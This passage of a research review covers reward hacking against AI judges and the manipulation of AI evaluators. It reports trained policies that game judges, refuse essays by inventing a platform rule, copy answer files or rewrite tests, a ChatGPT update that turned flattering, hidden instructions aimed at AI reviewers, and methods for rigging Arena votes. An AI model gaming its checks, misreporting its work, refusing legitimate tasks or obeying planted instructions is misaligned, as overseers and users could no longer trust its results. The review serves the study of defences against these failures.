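Predictions based on exposure were right in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the predicted exploit was text imitating a system message, which the judge accepted 30% of the time. But the judge accepted 26% of all the starting policy's answers, so the exploit scored barely above its group's average and training hardly reinforced it. The exploit that became common in that run was instead a claim of authority.

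The same mechanism can replace one exploit with another even when nobody blocks the first. Once most answers in a group contain an exploit that the judge accepts 61% of the time, the average acceptance rate approaches 61%. An exploit with a 90% acceptance rate then has an advantage, provided the policy still writes it occasionally. Lyu and colleagues designed four runs so that the exploit with the lower acceptance rate would win first. In three of them, the other exploit later took over. In the fourth, it disappeared from the policy's answers before this could happen.

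A developer who removes exploits in order of exposure therefore needs to measure exposure again after each fix and during training. The measurement before training identifies only the first exploit, and only among those the developer thought to look for.

### Biases planted in a judge

Open-ended tasks are harder to study because they have no answer key. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known bias to the reward. One AI judge scored each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. A second judge added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a particular feature, such as self-praise. The researchers trained the policy on only the total but could track the two parts separately.

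The experiments covered four biases on two kinds of task, general instructions and health questions. The 4-billion-parameter policy exploited the bias in six of the eight combinations, but at very different points in training. The odds ratio in the table compares the odds that good and bad answers had the feature tied to the bias early in training. A ratio below 1 means good answers were less likely than bad ones to have it.

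| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blessing phrases | Health | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | Health | 0.91 | 91 |
| Certain words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A particular format | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Health | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Exploitation tended to begin later when the feature rarely appeared in good answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that ordinary training then discourages the feature, whereas a feature that often accompanies good answers spreads along with them. Six runs are too few to determine the relationship precisely, but they complement the results on exposure. The second judge gave a reward whenever it detected its feature, so the differences in timing had to come mainly from how often the policy produced the feature and what else the reward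 favoured. The researchers suspect that two biases went unexploited because the policy rarely produced the features in those tasks.

The policy began to exploit the bias towards self-praise almost 400 steps later than the bias towards blessing phrases, but the self-praise bias did more damage. On HealthBench, a test of health answers, the original policy scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1, while training with the blessing bias resulted in a score of 43.2.

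Some of the damage did not show up on Arena-Hard, another benchmark, where an AI judge compares pairs of answers. The policy trained on instructions with the self-praise bias scored 10.5, compared with 8.5 for the policy trained without a planted bias. The benchmark's judge may reward some of the same features.

### Judges that reason before grading

A judge that reasons before grading might detect such tricks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned judges to imitate a larger gold judge. Some gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, as they had learned to do from the gold judge.

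Every policy trained against a judge that scored immediately eventually received nearly the maximum reward from that judge but low scores from the gold judge. This happened with judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, much as gold scores had with larger reward models in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

With the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. But when the researchers read the answers of a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters, they found that it had stopped doing the tasks. Asked for an essay about habits that lead to success, it refused, made up a platform policy against writing essays, and added a note praising its own refusal. It used this strategy in all 100 or so answers they inspected. The gold judge still scored such answers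 highly after the researchers rewrote the grading instructions to target the strategy.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6%, between Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and OpenAI's o3 (92.4%).

This is a serious problem for experiments that use a model as the gold reward, because a rising gold reward is not enough to show that answers are improving unless someone also reads them or checks them in another way. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and judges trained without it did not produce the effect. The reasoning judges may have picked up the gold judge's systematic errors along with its skills, so a policy that exploited those errors in one judge also exploited them in the other.

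The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict these results. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the 14B judge that scored immediately reached 87.8, the 4B reasoning judge 85.9, and an 8B reasoning judge that had never seen the gold judge's reasoning 86.0. The last two scored almost the same, yet only the 4B judge led to policies that the gold judge rated highly. Rafailov and colleagues had similarly found that with DPO, the accuracy of the implicit reward model had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's answers.

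### Larger policies and longer runs

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from a more capable policy. As a baseline for testing a remedy, the researchers trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition maths, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself, and the policy started slightly below that level.

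Unlike Wang's small policies, this one clearly improved at first. Its accuracy peaked at 72.6%, compared with 77.3% for a policy trained on an answer key. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge became steadily worse at distinguishing the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. An even weaker judge failed sooner. Gao and colleagues found the same rise and fall with reward models, so the pattern also appears with an AI judge and a far more capable policy.

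The researchers could see the peak only because they had an answer key. A developer who uses a judge because no key exists would see the reward rise throughout training and would not know when to stop. Even if training had stopped at the peak, this policy would have gained only a little over half of what the answer key made possible.

Short runs can miss exploits. Wang's runs lasted 150 to 250 steps and those of Lyu and colleagues lasted 300, but the invented refusals appeared only after 700 steps or more. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, exploits took off after roughly 300 rewards. At its natural rate of less than 0.03 rewards per step, the original policy would have needed over 10,000 steps to collect that many. Their 300-step runs without planted exploits therefore do not show that a longer run would be safe.

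Larger policies might need far fewer attempts to find an exploit. If a policy found one by reasoning about its judge, the exposure that developers measured before training could have been close to zero.

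## Manipulation of AI evaluators in public use

Researchers controlled both the judge and the policy in the training experiments. In public use, people have a reason to look for flaws in the evaluator, because a good score can sell a model, get a paper accepted or fill a hotel. However, outsiders rarely see every vote or answer, and several of the studies below show only that an attack would work, not that anyone has carried one out.

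### Rigging votes on a leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a public ranking of AI models that began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site calculates scores from the votes using the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use for reward models. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. As on a rating platform, anyone can contribute, and a high position is good publicity for the developer.

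The site hides the models' names until after the vote, so a dishonest voter first has to work out which model wrote which answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), by researchers at Google and four universities, shows that this is easy. Asking "Who are you?" revealed a model's family more than 90% of the time, but the site discards votes when an answer names the model. The researchers therefore collected 50 answers to the same prompt from a target model and 50 from other models, and trained a simple classifier on the word counts. With well-chosen prompts, it recognized most targets with over 95% accuracy.

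They then used records of about 1.7 million real votes to simulate an attacker who voted only when the classifier detected the target. Raising the fifth-ranked model to first place took 3,127 votes, but the attacker had to enter about 206,000 prompts to cast them, because the target appeared only about once in 66 prompts. Moving a top-five model by one place took between 163 and 3,125 votes. The model that required the most already had 77,509 votes, just as a restaurant with many honest reviews needs more fakes to change its average.

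Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made the attack more efficient by also voting when the target wasn't one of the two models. This works because the site fits all the scores together. If the target ranks just behind model B, a vote for model C over B can lower B's score enough for the target to overtake it. In a simulation where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 of these votes raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with about four when the attacker voted only on the target. The target rose by five or six places even when it never appeared in the rigged comparisons. But the targets started at about 92nd out of 129 on average, and climbing ten places from there is worth much less to a developer than moving from second to first.

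Without defences, the first attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for training the classifier. The site already had bot protection, limits on how fast people could vote and checks for malicious users, and it was adding a login and a CAPTCHA. The researchers also proposed ignoring votes on prompts that someone had already used. An attacker would then have to train a new classifier for each prompt at about $2.20, so the 206,000 prompts in the example would cost about $450,000.

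This would hardly hinder the target model's developer, who can check each answer against a log of everything the model writes or add a hidden watermark to the text. The defence is therefore weakest against developers, who have the most to gain.

Min and colleagues tested another defence, which discards votes that contradict the models' past results. It reduced the gain from about ten places to six or seven. An attacker could also avoid suspicion by voting like an ordinary user about 20% of the time. This cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the attacker's gain by less than 15%.

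Both studies show that vote rigging is possible, but neither shows that it has happened. In January 2025 the operator said it knew of no attempts. That is only mildly reassuring, because some of the simulated attacks were hard to detect.

### Testing many versions and publishing one

A developer can also get an inflated score without rigging votes. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Arena let some developers test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

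Choosing the best of many scores is best-of-*n* sampling applied to whole models, and it selects for lucky errors as well as quality. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

The operator, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. This is true, but a developer can exploit that noise by publishing only the best score. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies and each score has a standard error of 10 points, roughly what the intervals in the live test imply. On average, the best copy will score about 20 points above the model's true level.

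The dispute is mainly about how large the effect is and how long it lasts. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their simulation, about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena objected that the result depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive, to about 5.5 once the published version has received another 3,000. LMArena also argued that the site should help developers find their best model. However, a version that wins on Arena may be better overall or only better at pleasing Arena's voters.

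Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of the 27 versions Meta tested privately, so they don't show how much Meta gained from the testing. The evidence is better for the version Meta entered publicly, which ranked second. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from the operator that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that Meta had labelled the model experimental, but many users assumed it was the one Meta was releasing. The released model did not give the expressive, emoji-filled answers that voters had seen. The result resembles catalogue abuse, in which a seller attaches one product's reviews to another. Even if every vote was honest, the score could mislead anyone who used the released model.

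Developers can also train on the questions that the site's visitors ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of Arena's data. They trained three versions of a small model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from Arena. As that share increased, the win rate against a Llama model on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%, while scores on a general knowledge test fell slightly. LMArena pointed out that Arena-Hard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters. This objection is serious because a policy trained by Liu and colleagues did well on part of Arena-Hard by refusing to do the tasks.

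### Arena's position in 2026

After the dispute, LMArena made more information public. Its *Chatbot Arena Policy* promised a list of retired models from June 2025 and, from July, all the votes behind the public ranking. Outsiders can use these votes to check the scores, but an attacker could also exploit them. The strongest strategy tested by Min and colleagues used past votes to calculate which new vote would help the target model most.

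The same policy explicitly allows every developer to test several versions before release. Singh and colleagues had instead asked for a strict limit on private versions and permanent publication of every score.

Other rules address the Llama 4 problem more directly. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers must confirm in writing that the model they test before release is the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it. Arena's policy, updated in April 2026, also treats scores as preliminary until the model's public release. These rules would not stop a developer from tuning the released model to please voters.

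Arena itself now has more at stake, since investors valued it at $3.1 billion in October 2026 (IT之家, *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元*, 2026). It has a conflict of interest because it sells detailed evaluations to AI developers, including companies whose models it ranks, though this is not evidence that it favours its customers. Arena has also added an alignment ranking, which covers whether a model takes actions nobody requested or falsely claims to have finished a task. Developers could try to optimize for this ranking too.

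Even without private testing, the top score on a leaderboard tends to be partly luck. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) examined 14 AI benchmarks and found that correcting for this luck changed the top score by more than one percentage point on seven of them. On 12, the data could not separate the leader from at least one other model. Users may already suspect this. The eight computer scientists interviewed for *The Trust Paradox* (2026) all distrusted leaderboard rankings but still used them as a rough guide.

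### User approval as a reward

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and it became noticeably more flattering, validated users' doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers to the reward, but nobody seems to have set out to manipulate anything.

In its early May account, OpenAI wrote that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It added that user feedback can favour agreeable answers and had probably amplified the shift.

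A small change in the weight given to user approval can reverse which answer training rewards more. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 on the main reward and 5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 6 and 8. If user approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 6.6 to 6.4. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher by the same margin. Frankel and Kartik's advice to give less weight to data that is easy to manipulate would apply here, although they had deliberate manipulation in mind.

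The update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. The trial was unlikely to reveal the problem because, like the reward it was supposed to check, it depended on how users responded.

The episode is a real case of a widely used model becoming more flattering after its developer, OpenAI, changed the reward. It does not show how much the thumbs-up data contributed, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation only an early assessment.

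### Papers written for AI reviewers

Some reviewers of scientific papers now use language models to help write their reports, which gives authors a reason to try to influence the models. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that 17 preprints, with lead authors from 14 institutions, contained hidden instructions telling AI systems to give only positive reviews. The authors had hidden the instructions with white text or tiny fonts. One author defended the practice as a response to lazy reviewers who rely on AI. Nikkei Asia did not show that any of these attempts changed a decision.

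Small changes to a paper's visible text are harder for an editor to notice than hidden text, which can be found by searching the file. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Reviewer*, tested whether such changes raise the scores that four language models give to papers. They asked a model to review a paper and looked for passages of the paper that reappeared in the review. They then tried typos, changes in punctuation, synonyms or a different writing style in those passages, and kept the version that scored highest.

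The attacks succeeded on 71% to 92% of the papers, depending on the model and the method, but a one-point rise in the total of eight scores, such as originality and clarity, was enough to count as a success. The total rose by 2.4 to 4.7 points on average, or about 0.3 to 0.6 points per score. An increase of that size could affect the decision on a borderline paper but would rarely get a weak one accepted.

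Part of the increase may also be luck. The attack queried the model between 25 and 69 times per paper on average, and the researchers compared the best altered version with the original. If a model's total score varied randomly with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the highest of 50 scores for an unchanged paper would be about 3.4 points above that paper's average. A fairer comparison would give the unchanged paper the same number of attempts.

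The test shows what an author could achieve with access to the reviewer's model. A real author usually wouldn't know which model a reviewer uses, or whether the reviewer uses one. But if an attack worked, detectors of AI-written text would be of little help, because they don't look for typos that mislead a model.

### Agents that improve their own instructions

Some companies let one language model rewrite the instructions of another and keep whichever version an AI judge scores highest. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. No person gained from the wrong scores, but the search for higher scores repeatedly found flaws in the judging.

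In one loop, the optimizer had to improve the judge itself, which rated the quality of 54 software directories. The optimizer rewrote the judge's instructions until the judge agreed with human engineers on 80% of a 15-directory subset. On all 54, agreement was only 51.9%. These percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge agreed with the engineers on only 16 of the other 39 directories, or 41%.

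The second figure measures agreement with a model's labels rather than with people's. Engineers had scored only the 15 directories, so for the other 39 Wahi used labels from a model that had come within 0.3 points of the engineers' scores on average. Some of the disagreement could come from bad labels, but the drop still shows that a judge can look much better on the examples used to tune it than on new ones.

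Agreement on the 54 directories fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of rewriting the grading criteria to make them clearer. It rose to 51.9% when Wahi required the judge to give its reasons before its score instead of after. This gain of five directories came from a single run, so the result needs repeating elsewhere.

In another loop, an optimizer found that certain keywords in an agent's explanations raised the judge's scores, and it changed the agent's instructions to include them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent did not get better at finding defects. Researchers had produced similar results in controlled training runs, but this system was doing commercial work.

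An agent that can open files may not need to fool the judge at all. Some agents found saved results in their working directory that contained the expected answers, and copied them. They scored 47 out of 47 on a contract test, while the same agent scored 68.1% when it couldn't open any files. The answer key for one question wrongly counted an ordinary full stop as a fatal violation, so a perfect score was itself a sign of cheating.

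The optimizer could also learn from accidental errors. A software bug had marked some contracts as compliant although they lacked required tax clauses. When the agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the judge counted this as a mistake, and the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions.

Wahi's report demonstrates these failures in real use, but it covers one organization's systems and one family of models. Other researchers can't rerun the tests because the systems are private. The report also doesn't show how common such failures are, since Wahi recorded only the ones that turned up during other work.

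### When an AI reads the reviews

Rating platforms now put AI-written summaries above their reviews, so hotels and sellers gain from favourable summaries. Which? (2026) compared Tripadvisor's summaries with recent guest reviews. The summary for one hotel in Cape Verde described its cleanliness as "spotless". Between December 2025 and April 2026, guests had posted 32 one- and two-star reviews of the hotel, and 14 of them reported that someone in the party had fallen seriously ill. When Which? asked Tripadvisor's chatbot about food poisoning there, it answered that this was "quite unlikely".

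Tripadvisor rejected the premise of the investigation and pointed out that users can click through to the reviews. It said its system suppresses summaries for hotels with warnings about serious incidents such as deaths or sexual assaults, and that it was looking into the chatbot's errors. Google's summary of the same hotel mentioned illness, so the omission was avoidable. But Which? chose hotels with serious complaints, so the examples don't show how often summaries leave out warnings.

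Which? found no manipulation, and the summaries could be wrong even if every review was honest. Tripadvisor says the summaries highlight what reviewers mention most often. If 300 of a hotel's 1,000 reviewers praise its cleanliness and 40 report food poisoning, a summary of the most common themes would call the hotel clean but might omit the food poisoning, which many travellers would want to know about.

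The same method could make fake reviews more effective. If 150 honest guests praised the cleanliness and 150 complained about it, 100 fake reviews could tip the summary towards praise. The complaints would still be on the site, but a traveller who read only the summary would miss them.

The study of Amazon's AI summaries discussed earlier comes closer to demonstrating this, because sellers who had manipulated their reviews got more positive summaries than similar sellers. But those sellers may have bought the reviews to influence human shoppers and gotten better summaries only as a side effect.

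Reviews also reach people through general AI assistants. A study commissioned by Trustpilot covered 804,491 AI answers about 1,926 brands in March 2026, according to Business Quarter's *AI discovery increases scrutiny of review integrity* (2026). The answers cited Trustpilot at least twice as often as any other review site. That same month, Italy's competition authority fined Trustpilot €4 million over the authenticity and representativeness of its reviews. Trustpilot disputes the authority's findings and plans to appeal.

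The citation counts show that assistants use reviews, but not whether fake reviews change what they recommend. To test that, researchers could give a shopping assistant the same products with and without known fake reviews and compare its choices, as Akesson and colleagues did with human shoppers. There is reason to expect an effect, since the chatbots that Meng and colleagues tested rarely recognized machine-written reviews. An assistant that sees only the text of reviews would also lack the network of shared reviewers that helped He and colleagues identify sellers who buy fake reviews.

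## Which defences carry over from platforms to AI training

A platform defence is useful in AI training only if whatever makes it work on the platform is also present in training. For example, requiring a verified purchase deters some sellers because a fake review then costs them a product, but a policy (the model being trained) has no product to lose. Researchers have tested counterparts of most platform defences on reward models and AI judges, though usually with small policies and short training runs.

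### Evidence that is hard to fake

Amazon's "Verified Purchase" label confirms that the reviewer bought the product, which the text of a review cannot prove. The closest counterpart in training is a reward that a program calculates by running code, checking a proof or comparing an answer with a key, because confident prose does not affect the result. In Wang's runs, the policies that collapsed when the weakest judges supplied the reward did not collapse when an answer key supplied it.

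Rewards that are checked, for example against an answer key, have their own weaknesses. Kenton and colleagues found that a policy's reward on its training problems exceeded its reward on new problems by much more when the reward came from an answer key than when it came from an AI judge, though they do not know why.

A policy may also be able to tamper with the check. In the coding tasks of *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a policy could rewrite the tests that decided whether its code worked. It first tried this and failed, then went back to solving the tasks properly, and later rewrote the tests successfully. Passing them was then no longer evidence that the code worked, just as a recruited Amazon reviewer's real purchase is not evidence that the review is honest.

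Wahi saw something similar in a loop meant to improve a judge of software quality. The optimizer replaced all of the judge's grading criteria with a placeholder, and its replies no longer contained ratings. The scoring software then filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. Because a constant 3 was closer to the human ratings than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system kept the broken instructions.

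Wahi's later system prevents agents from opening files that contain the answers. The system rejects any change that fails its mechanical checks, even if an AI judge has approved it. Some test cases are impossible for an honest agent to pass, so a perfect score reveals cheating. Which? used much the same idea when it bought reviews for a business with no customers.

Verification carries over well to AI training, although it doesn't deter cheating there by making it expensive. A policy that has learned to get around a check can do so in every answer with no extra effort, so the check itself has to be sound. Verification also works only for qualities that a program can check, which excludes some, such as whether a letter is tactful.

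### Several kinds of evidence

The best platform classifier in the Amazon study combined text, images, metadata and shared reviewers. The usual counterpart in training is an ensemble, in which several reward models or judges score the same answer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They optimized policies against the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement:

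$$R = \bar r - \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(r_i-\bar r)^2$$

Here *k* is the number of reward models, *r̄* is their average score and *λ* sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose the five models score an exploit 9, 5, 5, 5 and 5, and all score an honest answer 5.5. The exploit has the higher average, 5.8, but its lowest score is 5, and with *λ* at 0.5 the penalty reduces its average to about 4.5. Both cautious rules would therefore choose the honest answer.

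With best-of-*n* sampling, neither cautious rule led to overoptimization, even when the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons and chose from up to 12,500 answers. Plain averaging led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty stopped it without a notable loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold reward.

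But neither rule would have helped if all five models had given the exploit a 9. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the first and longest stage of training) than when they differed only in later fine-tuning. Some exploits still succeeded because every member made the same kind of error. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members' errors are unbiased, the gap to the best achievable gold reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* for *n* members, so halving the gap takes four times as many members. The proof does not cover errors that the members share.

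Judges from different companies share many errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 items that asked whether one sentence follows from, contradicts or is neutral towards another. Each item had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is roughly

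$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\phi}$$

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item.

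| Dataset | Majority vote of nine judges | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The comparison slightly favours the single judge, because a developer would have to know in advance which judge is best. Better ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved.

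Kohli's judges graded fixed items, with no policy being optimized against them. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, added some optimization by having judges choose the best of 32 answers to each maths problem. A panel of five judges, using their average score, chose a correct answer on 10.0% of the 120 test problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single judge, a difference that could be due to chance. The panel beat the average single judge by 2.8 percentage points (95% range 0.3 to 5.8). About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32, so the panel missed most of the problems it could have got right.

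Ensembles of reward models are a weak version of the platform defence because all the models score the same answer. A platform's classifier can use both the review text and shared reviewers, so a seller who fixes the text can still be caught through the reviewer network. A closer counterpart in AI training would combine a judge with evidence that doesn't depend on reading the answer, such as whether the code runs.

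*Rubric Dropout* (2026) instead varies the evidence over time, randomly dropping some of the judge's grading criteria at each training step so that a templated answer cannot rely on any one of them. This should reduce the reward for narrow tricks, but a template that only appears to satisfy every criterion would still score full marks whichever ones were kept.

### Retraining on new exploits

A filter trained on last year's fakes misses new ones, so platforms keep retraining. Developers can do the same by collecting comparisons of the policy's latest answers and refitting the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran this cycle four times in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a 410-million-parameter policy answered 1,000 instructions, a much larger gold model labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained a new reward model and then the policy.

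Overoptimization weakened with each round but was still present after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Reward models trained on the comparisons from all rounds did far better than those trained on only the latest. The older comparisons might matter because old exploits can return. In the study by Dalvi and colleagues, the spammer went back to earlier tricks once the spam filter no longer detected them.

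Wolf and colleagues also compared ways of starting each new round. Restarting from the original policy was robust but lost earlier progress. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early overoptimization. Platforms can't reset sellers in this way, because sellers remember what worked.

Four rounds may be too slow when a policy finds exploits quickly. In *CoRe* (2026), a video generator was producing outputs that a fixed reward model overrated within only a few hundred updates, and picture quality fell while the reward rose. CoRe therefore continually refits the reward model on the generator's current samples.

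*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds rules without refitting the reward model. Every few steps, a separate language model reads a sample of the policy's answers, looks for a new trick and writes at most one rule against it. A judge then penalizes answers that break the current rules. The system drops rules that the policy no longer breaks, which keeps the list short but risks the same forgetting as in the spam game. If the trick returned, the language model could write the rule again, but only after a delay.

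Retraining carries over, and a developer is better placed to do it than a platform because it can generate as many new examples as it needs from the policy. Labelling them correctly is harder. In the experiment by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model was correct by definition, but human annotators would have to judge answers that training has made persuasive. If an exploit fooled them, their labels would train the next reward model to accept it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt together can end up with a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

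### Fast removal and early stopping

Amazon often deleted fake reviews too late to stop sellers from profiting. An AI developer has an advantage because it can undo the damage completely by restoring a copy of the policy saved before the exploit, provided that nobody has released the later version. But the developer has to notice the exploit first, which is hard to do from the training reward because it keeps rising.

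A check at the wrong time can mislead. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, the policy temporarily stopped rewriting the tests and solved tasks properly. A developer who checked it during that period would have concluded that it had stopped for good.

A fixed limit on KL divergence works without anyone having to detect the gaming, but nobody knows where to set it. In Wang's runs, a 0.5B policy under a 3B judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 at 5 to 7 nats. A 1.5B policy under a 7B judge reached it at about 14 to 16 nats in the two runs that measured it. A limit of 10 nats would have been too loose for the first pairing and stricter than necessary for the second. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty mostly works like stopping training earlier, so it has the same problem.

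*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a signal for when to stop training that needs no outside judge. The policy writes answers with the grading criteria in its prompt, and the signal is how much less probability it assigns to the same answers when the criteria are removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the criteria. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where a panel of stronger judges rated the policy highest, while the training reward peaked at or near the end of every run.

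An error of 100 steps is large in a short run. With a weak judge, the policy's score on the health test HealthBench peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The signal is still better than the training reward, which would have led the developer to keep training. Early stopping works better for developers than fast removal does for platforms, but it limits the damage without fixing the evaluator.

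### Penalties and public warnings

Yelp places an alert on a business's page for 90 days when it catches the business trying to manipulate its reviews. In *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform*, Watson, Matherly and Kirmani compared 4,963 businesses that received alerts between 2012 and 2023 with about 150,000 others. The alerted businesses' ratings began to rise almost four years before the alert and peaked at about 0.32 stars above the comparison level. The ratings returned to the comparison level as soon as the alert appeared and showed no significant overall rise in the next three years.

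The alert did not necessarily cause the drop. Yelp removes the suspicious reviews from the average when it posts the alert, and He and colleagues saw ratings on Amazon fall without any alert after sellers stopped recruiting reviewers. Yelp also doesn't choose at random which businesses get an alert. The three years without a clear relapse are better evidence that the alert had an effect, although Yelp may have watched these businesses more closely after catching them.

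A randomized experiment with 303 people gives better evidence of how readers react. Those who saw an alert on a café's page were less willing to go there (4.26 on a seven-point scale, against 4.84 without the alert), but they rated Yelp's integrity higher (5.17 against 4.48). Gandhi and colleagues had worried that quiet removals leave shoppers as suspicious as before, and a visible alert may avoid this.

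Watson and colleagues also report that people who had reviewed a business during its alert later wrote better reviews. These later reviews, of around 140 words, received more "useful" votes but were only about one word longer on average.

The AI counterpart is to detect exploits during training and remove their reward. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) uses a monitor built from the hidden states, or internal activations, of an earlier version of the model. The developer keeps the monitor fixed while training a policy on coding tasks, and subtracts reward from answers the monitor flags. In three runs with different random seeds, exploitation stayed low, and after 720 steps the policies solved more new tasks honestly than either the starting model or policies trained without the monitor. *From Rebound to Remedy* also computes a score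 from hidden states and uses it to weaken the training signal from suspicious answers, which suppressed the rewriting of tests.

These results are encouraging because the policies learned to do the tasks instead of just avoiding the monitor. But the monitor is also a learned evaluator, so a policy that trains against it for long enough may find exploits it misses. Blocking one exploit can also lead the policy to another, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues. The invented refusals that Liu and colleagues found appeared only after 700 steps or more, so 720 steps is not a long test.

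Public warnings have no real counterpart in AI training, because a policy has no customers to lose. Telling a policy the rules doesn't achieve much either. In some runs, Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to confirm correct solutions and criticize only real flaws, but rewarded it for making every solution look wrong. It nitpicked just as much as a model instructed to attack.

### Outside audits

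Platforms' removal counts don't measure how many fakes they miss, which is why undercover purchases are informative. A developer can similarly audit a policy by grading its answers with an evaluator that wasn't used in training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies on medical and science questions, using one judge to mark which listed criteria each answer met. Three stronger judges from different companies then checked the same criteria.

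The audit covered criteria for which the policy had just begun to earn credit. When GPT-4o-mini was the training judge, all three outside judges rejected 39% of these criteria in medicine early in training and 65% later. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. With a stronger training judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% across the two subjects and did not trend upwards.

The stronger judge did not solve every problem. Judges using the list of criteria preferred the trained policy, but judges comparing whole answers without the list preferred the original model. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, and an auditor using a better judge with the same list would have missed this decline.

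Afrin and Shihab prove that outside evidence is necessary. If every judge adds two points for a confident tone, no analysis of their scores can distinguish this from confident answers really being two points better. An outside measure has errors of its own, so they suggest using two whose errors are unrelated, such as a mechanical check and a judge from a different source. This can take a lot of data. They had 80 pairs of answers from a real maths task, but their method needed roughly 100,000 for a useful guarantee.

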